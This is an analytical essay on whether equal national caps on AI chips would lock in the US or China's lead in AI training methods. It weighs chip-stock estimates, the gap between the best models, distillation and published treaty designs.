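# Whether equal AI chip caps would entrench the lead of the state ahead in methods

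## What an equal chip cap limits and what it leaves free

AI chips are the specialised processors developers use to train and run large AI models. Governments that wanted to slow AI development by treaty would probably start with these chips, because the most capable models need thousands of them and inspectors can find and count them. The simplest such treaty between two rival states is an equal cap, which limits each state to the same total of AI chips. The United States and China are the obvious parties, because their companies do most of the most advanced AI development.

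The objection to an equal cap can be illustrated with two imaginary states, A and B, that each hold one million chips. A's researchers have found training methods that reach any given level of capability with a third of the computation B's researchers need. A can therefore do with one million chips what B could do only with three million. The cap leaves that advantage in place and prevents B from compensating by buying more chips, so B would refuse to sign or would ask for something in return.

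Salib (2026) says in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. This is the political half of the objection, a prediction about what a government will accept. Whether an equal cap would hold the lagging state back is a separate question, and the answer depends on quantities that people often group together as "the AI lead".

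### Compute, methods and the lead

Compute is the amount of calculation that a stock of chips can deliver or that a training run uses. Training runs are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Chip stocks are usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A cap needs a unit of this kind because, if it counted chips, a state could replace old ones with faster ones and double its compute without breaking the limit. The unit is still rough because it ignores memory, which also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues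 judge that it matters less than speed.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, owing to its methods: the architecture of the model, the training procedure, the choice of data. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A state's lead in methods is the ratio of its algorithmic efficiency to the other state's. In the example, A's lead is 3, and because the two states have equal chips, A also has three times B's effective compute.

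Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate Scher and colleagues adopt, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. On that trend, a lead of 3 equals one year of progress. A single discovery can produce a larger lead. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of progress. A state that made such a discovery under an equal cap and kept it secret would gain as much as if it had 7.2 times as many chips. Google's researchers published the transformer, and developers everywhere adopted it. A chip cap neither requires nor prevents such diffusion, the spread of methods from the leading state to the lagging one through publication, hiring, copying or theft.

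The leading state is the one whose best models are more capable, which may not be the one with the better methods. A state could lead because of its chips alone, and an equal cap would then remove its lead.

### Why chips and not ideas

Most of the case for limiting chips concerns inspection. Scher and colleagues describe a supply chain dominated by a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors inside them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has the beginnings of a separate chain, but they still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible.

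Finished chips are harder to track, especially in small clusters. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to detect from its footprint and power draw, and intelligence services can probably locate one with 10,000. The authors are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. An inspector can therefore check a national total well enough to notice a large violation, but could miss some small ones.

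Nothing comparable exists for methods. A better training procedure may amount to a few pages of code and the experience of the people who wrote it. Someone can copy it without leaving anything missing from an inventory, and satellites can't detect it. Researchers are a partial exception, because a government can count them. Scher and colleagues estimate the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and report a common belief that a core of some hundreds is critical to frontier work. An agreement could track many of these people through interviews and employment records, which would show who is working on what but not how good their methods are. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative approach to AI unnoticed.

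### Four kinds of limit

"Capping compute" can mean several different things, and an argument about fairness that holds for one may fail for another.

A cap on the national stock equalises each state's total number of H100-equivalents. Each state can still divide its total as it likes between training new models, running experiments and serving users, and can still improve its methods. The objection is about this kind of cap. The cap also needs a rule about location, because a count that stopped at the border would miss chips that companies rent in data centres abroad.

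A ceiling on any single training run sets the same maximum run size for everyone, but does very little to limit the number of chips each state holds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 11,700 days of work for one chip, so a state with a million H100s could finish about 85 runs of that size every day, while a state with 100,000 could finish eight or nine. Their largest permitted models would use the same compute, so any difference in capability between those models would come from methods. But developers find better methods by trying out ideas, and the state with more chips could try out ten times as many. A ceiling on runs can therefore favour that state by leaving it free to develop better methods.

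A limit on growth equalises how fast states' chip stocks expand, so the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose one state has five times as many chips as another, and both double their stocks each year, the most the limit allows. After three years the ratio is still five to one, but the gap in absolute numbers is eight times as large. In Plan A, for example, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Rodriguez and Cox discuss, nations use tradable limits on compute to hold growth to one doubling a year.

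A ban on certain research limits methods, the other factor in the equation. If it holds, neither state improves its methods, but each keeps what its researchers knew when the agreement was signed, so a lead of 3 remains a lead of 3 unless diffusion reduces it. An equal stock of chips combined with a research ban would come closest to freezing the two states' relative position, which is odd because the ban is also the usual answer to the complaint that chip limits leave methods free.

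### The two main published designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, proposes a short treaty built around a ceiling on training runs. The agreement published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025 is much longer and combines a ceiling with custody of chips and restrictions on research. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks) until developers know how to build it safely.

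| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs | above 10²⁴ FLOP | above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for further training of models older than the agreement |
| Oversight of smaller runs | regulation above 10²¹ FLOP | prior approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
| Duties concerning chips | states report large concentrations | clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into declared facilities open to inspectors |
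| Research on training methods | no restriction | some research banned, some monitored |
| National chip totals | none | none |
| Revision of the limits | conference at least once a year | a technical body proposes changes; the US and China each hold a veto |

The two figures of 10²⁴ measure slightly different quantities. Miotti counts operations in 32-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher.

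Neither design divides chips between states. Miotti's treaty equalises only the maximum size of each training run, so a state with ten times its rival's chips keeps them. States also promise to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, but the treaty specifies no amounts. The MIRI draft lets chip production continue and presumes approval for sales between members. Its governing council, at first just the United States and China, may limit the total number of AI chips that manufacturers produce in a year to slow any breakout (a secret or open breach of the agreement to gain a decisive advantage). The draft has no formula for dividing that production between states, and MIRI's *Summary*, which goes through all fifteen articles, describes no national shares either. The draft does give the two states equal authority, since each can veto decisions and inspectors from both must approve in writing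 any training run above 10²² FLOP.

The designs differ in how they treat methods. Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article as an advance that either cuts the resources needed for advanced AI or raises its capabilities, but it leaves research into such advances free. Instead, it lowers the compute ceiling as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years to hold capability constant. A single ceiling also cannot hold two states with different methods to the same capability. If one state's methods are three times as efficient, a ceiling set for those methods limits the other state's best run to a third of the intended effective compute. A ceiling set for the lagging state's methods lets the leading state reach three times the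 intended level. Miotti's separate ban on human-level AI, which applies regardless of compute, would cap the leading state's advantage but would not remove it below that level.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research because they expect capabilities to keep rising through better methods if an agreement limits only compute. As methods improve, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring would have to shrink threefold a year to give the same assurance. Starting from 16 H100s, that threshold would fall below a single chip within three years. Their agreement would therefore ban or monitor work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and developers would have to open their code and data to the agreement's staff.

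The leading state has grounds to complain about the draft agreement. Inspectors who read its training code may carry methods to its rival, and the paper lists the leak of sensitive information among the risks. The paper also says that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The leading state would keep some of its advantage, since both states could go on running the models they already had, and its models would be better. But while the draft would deny the lagging state a chance to overtake through research, it would also require the leading state to stop extending its lead and to show its rival how it trains.

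### The equal cap as a test case

No known published proposal would give two rival states equal national chip totals, though a less prominent one may exist. When governments and commentators discuss national quantities, they usually have unequal ones in mind. Under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, the United States capped the number of advanced chips that exporters could send to most countries. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that export rules should keep America's total compute ahead. Washington and Beijing have reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but American chip restrictions are tightening.

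The equal cap is a simplified case, useful for testing fairness because it makes one of the two factors exactly equal. If equal totals would still favour one side, a negotiator cannot defend a more complicated treaty as fair just by pointing to its equal numbers.

### What it means to entrench a lead

A cap entrenches a lead when it leaves the leading state further ahead at a given later date than it would have been if no state had signed.

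If the leading state has five times its rival's chips and methods that get twice as much from each chip, it has ten times the effective compute. An equal cap removes its advantage in chips but leaves its twofold lead in methods. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lead in methods stays the same for five years with or without the agreement. If the leading state would also have kept five times as many chips, the cap reduces its overall lead from tenfold to twofold and does not entrench it. But if the lagging state would have ended the five years with twice its rival's chips, the two would have drawn level in effective compute without the cap. With the cap, the leading state is still ahead by a factor of 2, so the cap has entrenched its lead. The agreement's terms and the states' methods are the same in both cases, so whether the cap entrenches the lead depends on how many chips each state would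 have bought without it.

People who make the objection often rely on one of two weaker claims. The first is that the cap preserves an existing gap. This claim compares the gap at a later date with the gap at signing, and it can be true in both of the cases above, including the one in which the lagging state gains enormously. A government may still resent an indefinite gap, which seems to be the point of "permanently" in Salib's forecast, but its complaint would then be about the length of the agreement, and an expiry date might address it.

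The other weaker claim is that the cap makes methods matter more. This must be true, because once the chips are equal, any remaining difference in effective compute comes from methods. Each state therefore has more reason to recruit researchers, guard its discoveries and steal its rival's. But the overall lead can shrink even if methods account for all of it. The cap may also change the lead in methods. The state with more skilled researchers might widen that lead by moving money from chips to people, or its progress might slow if the cap took away chips its researchers had been using for experiments.

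## Establishing which state leads, and in what

The objection to an equal cap assumes that the leading state is ahead because of its methods. American companies have the better models, but they also have far more chips, so a negotiator needs to know how much of their lead comes from chips and how much from methods. Nobody can measure methods directly, but analysts can estimate how many chips each side has and how far apart the best models are, then calculate how much methods must contribute.

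### How many chips each side has

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Barath Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. China's total consisted of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei. These figures don't adjust for chip speed, and Harithas notes that the gap in compute is wider because American companies have faster chips.

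Estimates of compute support his view. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks the industry, includes an October 2026 estimate based on customs records. By that estimate, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States, about seven times the roughly 10% that went to China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research, reports that China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the world average.

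The gap has been growing. The United States took 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the past year's sales make up more than half of all the compute ever sold, so national totals soon reflect recent purchases.

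Counting by owner gives a higher ratio. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and five American companies owned over 70%, about 14 times as much. These figures exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so the Chinese companies' 5% is about 1 million. Adding the median for smuggled chips raises China's total to about 1.7 million and lowers the ratio to about 8. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of 9.

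*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older, lower estimate of 5 to 1, with about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. But a supercomputer's location doesn't show who uses it, and Chinese companies rent a good deal of compute abroad. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. That month the American government began to require licences for chips going to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s, so the share may fall if officials enforce the rule.

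The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These totals include rented and smuggled chips. Harithas's figure is also 4.6 million, but only by coincidence, since he was counting chips of all speeds a year earlier.

A national compute ratio between 7 and 9 is therefore a reasonable working figure for 2026. The ratio of 3.1 is too low for this purpose.

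### Why the largest cluster may matter more than the total

A frontier training run needs many chips working together on one model. Chips that thousands of firms use to serve customers or rank videos add to a national total but do not help any of those firms train a better model. Harithas therefore argues that national totals are the wrong measure, and that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the Americans. The largest American training runs when he wrote used 100,000 chips. He thought China could already build clusters of that size, and could perhaps keep pace up to 500,000 chips and beyond.

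By Epoch AI's count, the compute of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 7% of the compute at the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. If the trend holds, the compute of the largest data centre will have doubled about twice more by then.

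Chinese laboratories can rent larger clusters, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

American compute is also spread among many owners. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese laboratories, barely 1%. A state with 15% of the world's compute could match OpenAI by putting two-thirds of it into one project. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

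Estimates of the compute ratio between American and Chinese laboratories vary more than estimates of the national ratio. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. IFP's estimate is 16 times, even after counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Part of the difference may arise because Parrack compares single companies, while IFP seems to compare each country's top laboratories as groups. Which estimate is right makes a large difference to the calculation below.

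The largest cluster is also an imperfect measure of which state leads. Epoch AI examined the spending of three AI companies, including the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took up a minority of their research compute. Most of the rest went to experiments. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compute policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that export controls affect a single training run less easily than a whole ecosystem. A laboratory that gathers all its chips for one run can produce an impressive model and still fall behind in the research needed for the next one.

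### How far apart the best models are

Analysts usually express the gap between models in months. Most measure it backwards, by how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. One can also measure it forwards, by how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level, but scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this requires guesses about future chips and talent. The calculation below requires the backward-looking gap.

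Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months, ranging from four to 14. It measures models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In data through December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 144.6. IFP estimates a gap of 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave the same figure in December 2026, based on dozens of tests. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported three to six months.

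These numbers may understate the American lead. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. There is some evidence that Chinese laboratories release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

The size of the lead also depends on the test. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464 on Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. On the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time. But Heffernan also reports that a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, performed far below the newest American models on cyber tasks. Users' preferences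 in ordinary conversation are probably a poor guide to the skills that would worry a rival government.

### Dividing the gap between chips and methods

To compare the gap with the chip ratio, an analyst has to convert months into effective compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If methods improve threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the effective compute of the best models grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3-fold a year. IFP seems to assume a similar rate, since it holds that 16 times the compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies growth of about 13-fold a year.

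A state that is 6.5 months behind therefore trails in effective compute by a factor of

12.3^(6.5/12) ≈ 3.9

Dividing 3.9 by the chip ratio gives the lead in methods. The result is above 1 if American methods are better and below 1 if Chinese methods are.

The threefold rate is the least certain input. Ho and colleagues measured progress only in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, so their estimate excludes gains from later stages of training. Estimates based on benchmark scores can exceed tenfold a year, though they also include what newer models learned from the outputs of older ones. If methods improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24.6-fold a year, or 5.7-fold in 6.5 months.

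| Chip ratio, United States to China | Lead in methods at 3x a year | Lead in methods at 6x a year | Gap at which methods would be equal, at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (CSIS, number of chips) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 months |
| 3.5 (Parrack, one laboratory against another) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 months |
| 7.2 (Epoch AI, compute supplied since 2022) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9.4 months |
| 9 (Parrack, national compute) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10.5 months |
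| 16 (IFP, top laboratories) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 13.3 months |

The United States leads in methods only at the two lowest chip ratios. Harithas's ratio is the wrong kind to use here because it ignores chip speed. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 deserves more weight, but if methods improve threefold a year, it gives the United States a lead of only a factor of 1.1, or about one month of progress. At a national ratio of 9, Chinese developers would get more than twice as much from their compute as American developers.

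Adding the two months for unreleased American models to the gap between models does not move the result across 1 at either ratio. The result rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at a ratio of 9, and from 1.1 to 1.7 at a ratio of 3.5.

Few analysts believe that the state with the weaker models has the better methods, though most of the table implies this if taken literally. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence in November 2025 that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 made better use of compute. More likely, the calculation credits Chinese methods with gains that came from elsewhere.

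### What distorts the result

Much of the distortion comes from distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts difficult problems and learns from its successes. A developer that trains its own model on the finished answers can give it some of the same skills with much less compute. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The newspaper also cites a report by Anthropic that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. When such data improve a Chinese model, the calculation counts gains from American compute as gains from Chinese methods.

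IFP estimates that distillation has recovered about 6.5 of the 13 months that the Chinese laboratories would otherwise have lost because they lacked chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told the newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation. If the gap grew to 13 months, the lead in methods at a national ratio of 9 would rise from 0.4 to 1.7, in favour of the United States.

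IFP's estimate can't settle the matter, though, because its 13 months is the lead that chips alone would produce if both sides had equally good methods. If Chinese methods were better, the gap would also be shorter than 13 months, and an analyst could easily but wrongly attribute the difference to distillation. IFP did check its estimate against experiments such as DeepSeek's, but ChinaTalk calls this evidence scarce.

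Sources also disagree about how much of China's overall progress comes from copying. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in the export controls. Brookings replies that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese papers contain real innovations which American researchers recognise.

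Methods also leak. Epoch AI describes how researchers talk to one another, change employers and reconstruct other people's work from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other laboratories released reasoning models of their own. Unlike distillation, this kind of diffusion improves the recipient's methods. Two states can therefore have similar methods even if most of the discoveries come from one of them, and the calculation can't show which one because it measures the methods in use.

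Adjusting for chip quality moves the result the other way. H100-equivalents usually reflect a chip's peak speed, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns does not alone show what a chip can do. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. If half of China's compute came from domestic chips that achieved half their rated performance in training, its usable compute would be three-quarters of the nominal figure, and a ratio of 9 would become 12. The lead in methods would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, meaning that China's developers would be getting even more out of their compute.

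Using national stocks in place of training runs may instead exaggerate the Chinese disadvantage. A ratio of 9 is too high if Chinese laboratories devote a larger share of their country's chips to frontier models than American laboratories do. It may also be too high because companies trained the models they released in 2026 partly on chips they had in 2025 or earlier, when the American share of new compute was smaller.

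With corrections this large, either state could be ahead in methods. There is little evidence that American developers now get several times as much from each chip as Chinese developers do. It is more plausible that they would be well ahead if Chinese laboratories lost access to American models and ideas. That access has already become more difficult, since Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The objection's premise is therefore doubtful for the methods each side uses now, but more plausible for those each could develop alone.

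### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient

A shortage of chips gives a laboratory a reason to find methods that need fewer of them. DeepSeek became the standard example in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, the company claimed to have trained it for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because training cost figures usually leave out earlier experiments. Still, outside observers generally accept that the company found ways to do more with fewer chips.

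Chinese laboratories have also adapted how they run models. The research firm SemiAnalysis mentions high batch sizes, where a chip processes many users' requests together, and disaggregated serving, where some chips process the prompt and others generate the answer. These techniques reduce the compute needed to serve customers and leave more for training, but they don't produce a more capable model from a given training run. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, so chip scarcity has slowed Chinese laboratories as well as leading them to use compute more efficiently.

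According to ChinaTalk, Anson Ho of Epoch doubts that scarcity gives a laboratory any lasting advantage in methods, and sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster. ChinaTalk adds that American laboratories can run more experiments, and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. A laboratory short of chips may well search harder for ways to save compute, but it can run fewer large experiments, and some methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

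Chinese companies would also struggle to keep such an advantage. Most publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their best models, so anyone can download and study them. DeepSeek's more efficient methods therefore reach American laboratories quickly, while the leading American companies keep more of their work secret.

Another test is how companies that are catching up divide their research compute. A company that learns from others should need fewer experiments and be able to use more of its compute for final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but considers three companies too few to draw a conclusion. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) quotes one figure in Chinese AI as believing that the country's developers are good at getting the most from a few chips but lack the appetite for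 risk needed to define the next paradigm. If that is right, China could match American methods on known problems and still be slower to find something like the transformer.

Talent will affect which state leads in methods in the future. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay there to work. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites a Stanford figure that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. But a first degree doesn't show where a researcher works now, and according to ChinaTalk, American laboratories probably still have the best people.

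## Calculating what an equal cap does to the lead

A leading state with 3.1 times its rival's chips and a 1.8-fold lead in methods has 3.1 × 1.8 ≈ 5.6 times its rival's effective compute. An equal cap cuts that to 1.8 times. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, chips account for about two-thirds of the original lead and methods for a third. The cap therefore removes the larger part of the lead at once but leaves the lead in methods, which inspectors cannot count.

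These inputs are the pair of estimates that suits the objection best, and the chip ratio of 3.1 is too low for national compute. At a national ratio of 9 and a lead in methods of 0.4, the cap would leave the leading state with less than half its rival's effective compute on the first day. But if Chinese laboratories could no longer distil American models, the lead in methods at the same chip ratio would be about 1.7, and the cap would cut the total lead from 15 to 1.7. A figure of 1.8 is therefore a fair stand-in for a state that really is ahead in methods, as the objection assumes.

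The leading state also objects to this first step, because it must give up chips or wait for its rival to catch up. If it has 3.1 times as many chips as its rival, it must switch off 68% of them or wait until the rival's stock roughly triples. If it has 9 times as many, it must switch off 89% or wait for a ninefold increase.

### The lead after five years

At any later date,

lead = chip ratio × lead in methods

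Under the cap the chip ratio is 1, so the lead is simply the lead in methods. The cap entrenches the lead if

lead in methods with the cap > chip ratio without the cap × lead in methods without the cap

If the cap doesn't affect methods, the lead in methods is the same with or without the cap, so it cancels out of the comparison. The cap then entrenches the lead only if the lagging state would by then have had more chips than its rival without the cap. If the lagging state would still have had fewer, then to entrench the lead the cap must widen the lead in methods by a larger factor than the chip ratio it removes.

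**Separate progress.** Suppose the two states learn nothing from each other. The leading state's methods improve threefold a year and the lagging state's 2.5-fold, so after t years

lead in methods = 1.8 × (3 / 2.5)^t

After five years the lead is 4.5. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so rates of sixfold and fivefold would give the same answer. The lead passes its original 5.6 a little over six years after signing, and after that the lagging state is further behind than when it signed. But without the cap, and with the chip ratio still at 3.1, the lead after five years would have been 13.9, so the cap has not entrenched the lead. The lagging state's government would still find that hard to explain to its public.

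**Copying.** Suppose instead that the lagging state always has the methods its rival had d months ago. If methods improve by a factor of g each year,

lead in methods = g^(d/12)

With g at 3, a lead of 1.8 corresponds to a delay of 6.4 months, close to the seven months an academic team took to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2. The lead stays constant as long as the delay and the rate of progress do. After five years, it is still 1.8 with the cap, compared with 5.6 without it.

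The formula also shows that the cap could backfire if the leading state responded with more secrecy. If that stretched the delay to 19 months, the lead in methods would reach 5.6 and the cap would gain the lagging state nothing. Starting from a chip ratio of 9 and a lead in methods of 1.7, the delay would have to reach about 30 months to cancel the cap's benefit. The faster methods improve, the larger the lead any delay produces. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that published estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, a delay of 6.4 months would produce a lead of about 9.

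Real states advance through their own research and through diffusion, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does both.

**Progress limited by experiments.** In the third case researchers have more ideas than they can test, and chips set the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, provide a suitable equation. If Q is the quality of a developer's algorithms,

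rate at which Q rises = θ × Q^φ × F(research compute, research labour)^λ

F combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort. The exponent λ allows for waste when many people work in parallel, θ is a constant, and φ describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. The same effort always produces the same percentage improvement when φ is 1, but improvements get harder to find when φ is below 1.

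If experiments are the bottleneck, extra researchers add nothing to F, and two states with equal research compute make equal efforts. With φ at 1, their methods improve at the same percentage rate and the lead stays at 1.8. With φ at 0.5, the leading state advances more slowly than its rival because it has already made the easier discoveries. If its methods initially improve threefold a year, its lead falls from 1.8 to about 1.15 in five years.

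Without the cap, the state with more chips would also improve its methods faster. Suppose its having 3.1 times as many chips explains the whole difference between threefold and 2.5-fold progress, so that the extra chips make progress only 20% faster. The uncapped lead after five years is again 13.9. If progress rose with the square root of compute, the same chips would make it 76% faster, and the lead in methods alone would reach 19.

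The table compares the cap with two futures without an agreement. In one, the chip ratio stays at 3.1. In the other, the lagging state builds faster and ends the five years with twice as many chips as its rival.

| How methods advance | Lead after five years with the cap | Without it, chip ratio still 3.1 | Without it, lagging state has twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate progress | 4.5 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
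| Copying at a constant delay | 1.8 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Limited by experiments (φ = 1) | 1.8 | 13.9 | 1.1 |

The cap entrenches the lead in none of the cases if the chip ratio would have stayed at 3.1 without it, and in all of them if the lagging state would have reached twice its rival's stock. How methods spread changes the size of the lead but not whether the cap entrenches it.

That future would be hard for the lagging state to achieve. To draw level in five years, its stock must grow 25% faster than its rival's each year if the ratio starts at 3.1, and 55% faster if it starts at 9. But the American share of new compute has recently been rising. A government that expects its own chip industry to reverse that trend will still use its own forecast in the calculation.

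The effect of a cap also depends on how long it lasts. If, without a cap, the lagging state's chip stock would rise steadily from a third of its rival's to twice its size over five years, the two would draw level after about three. With separate progress or copying, a cap that expired then would help the lagging state throughout, while a longer one would hold it back from that point on.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

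If discovery needs few chips, equalising chip supply will do little to equalise the pace of discovery. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the compute used to discover 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta and DeepSeek built into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each improvement, he estimated the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

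Many of the experiments used very little compute by current standards. Those in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, and a single H100 at half its peak speed could repeat them in a day. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations to test, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, which could be shown without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

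Barnett then asked how many of these improvements researchers could have made under a strict limit. Capping total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival states probably already have enough hardware to make such progress despite American export controls.

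These limits apply to a single research group, and a national cap of a million chips is far larger. Among improvements that used significant compute, the operations required are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and the hardware by 2.1. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with a million H100s could run a thousand such projects at a time. A ceiling on training runs could interfere with discovery more than a chip cap would, since Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would ban runs at that same 10²⁴ FLOP. But Barnett's figure adds up all the experiments in a paper, so the largest single run would be smaller.

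On its face, this is strong evidence against the view that experiments limit progress, but the method counts the compute behind published successes and misses earlier failures. It also leaves out later tests at larger scale, the secret methods of closed laboratories, and everything after pre-training. Barnett acknowledges these gaps and adds that researchers short of chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. He works at MIRI, whose draft treaty restricts research as well as chips, and his finding supports restricting both.

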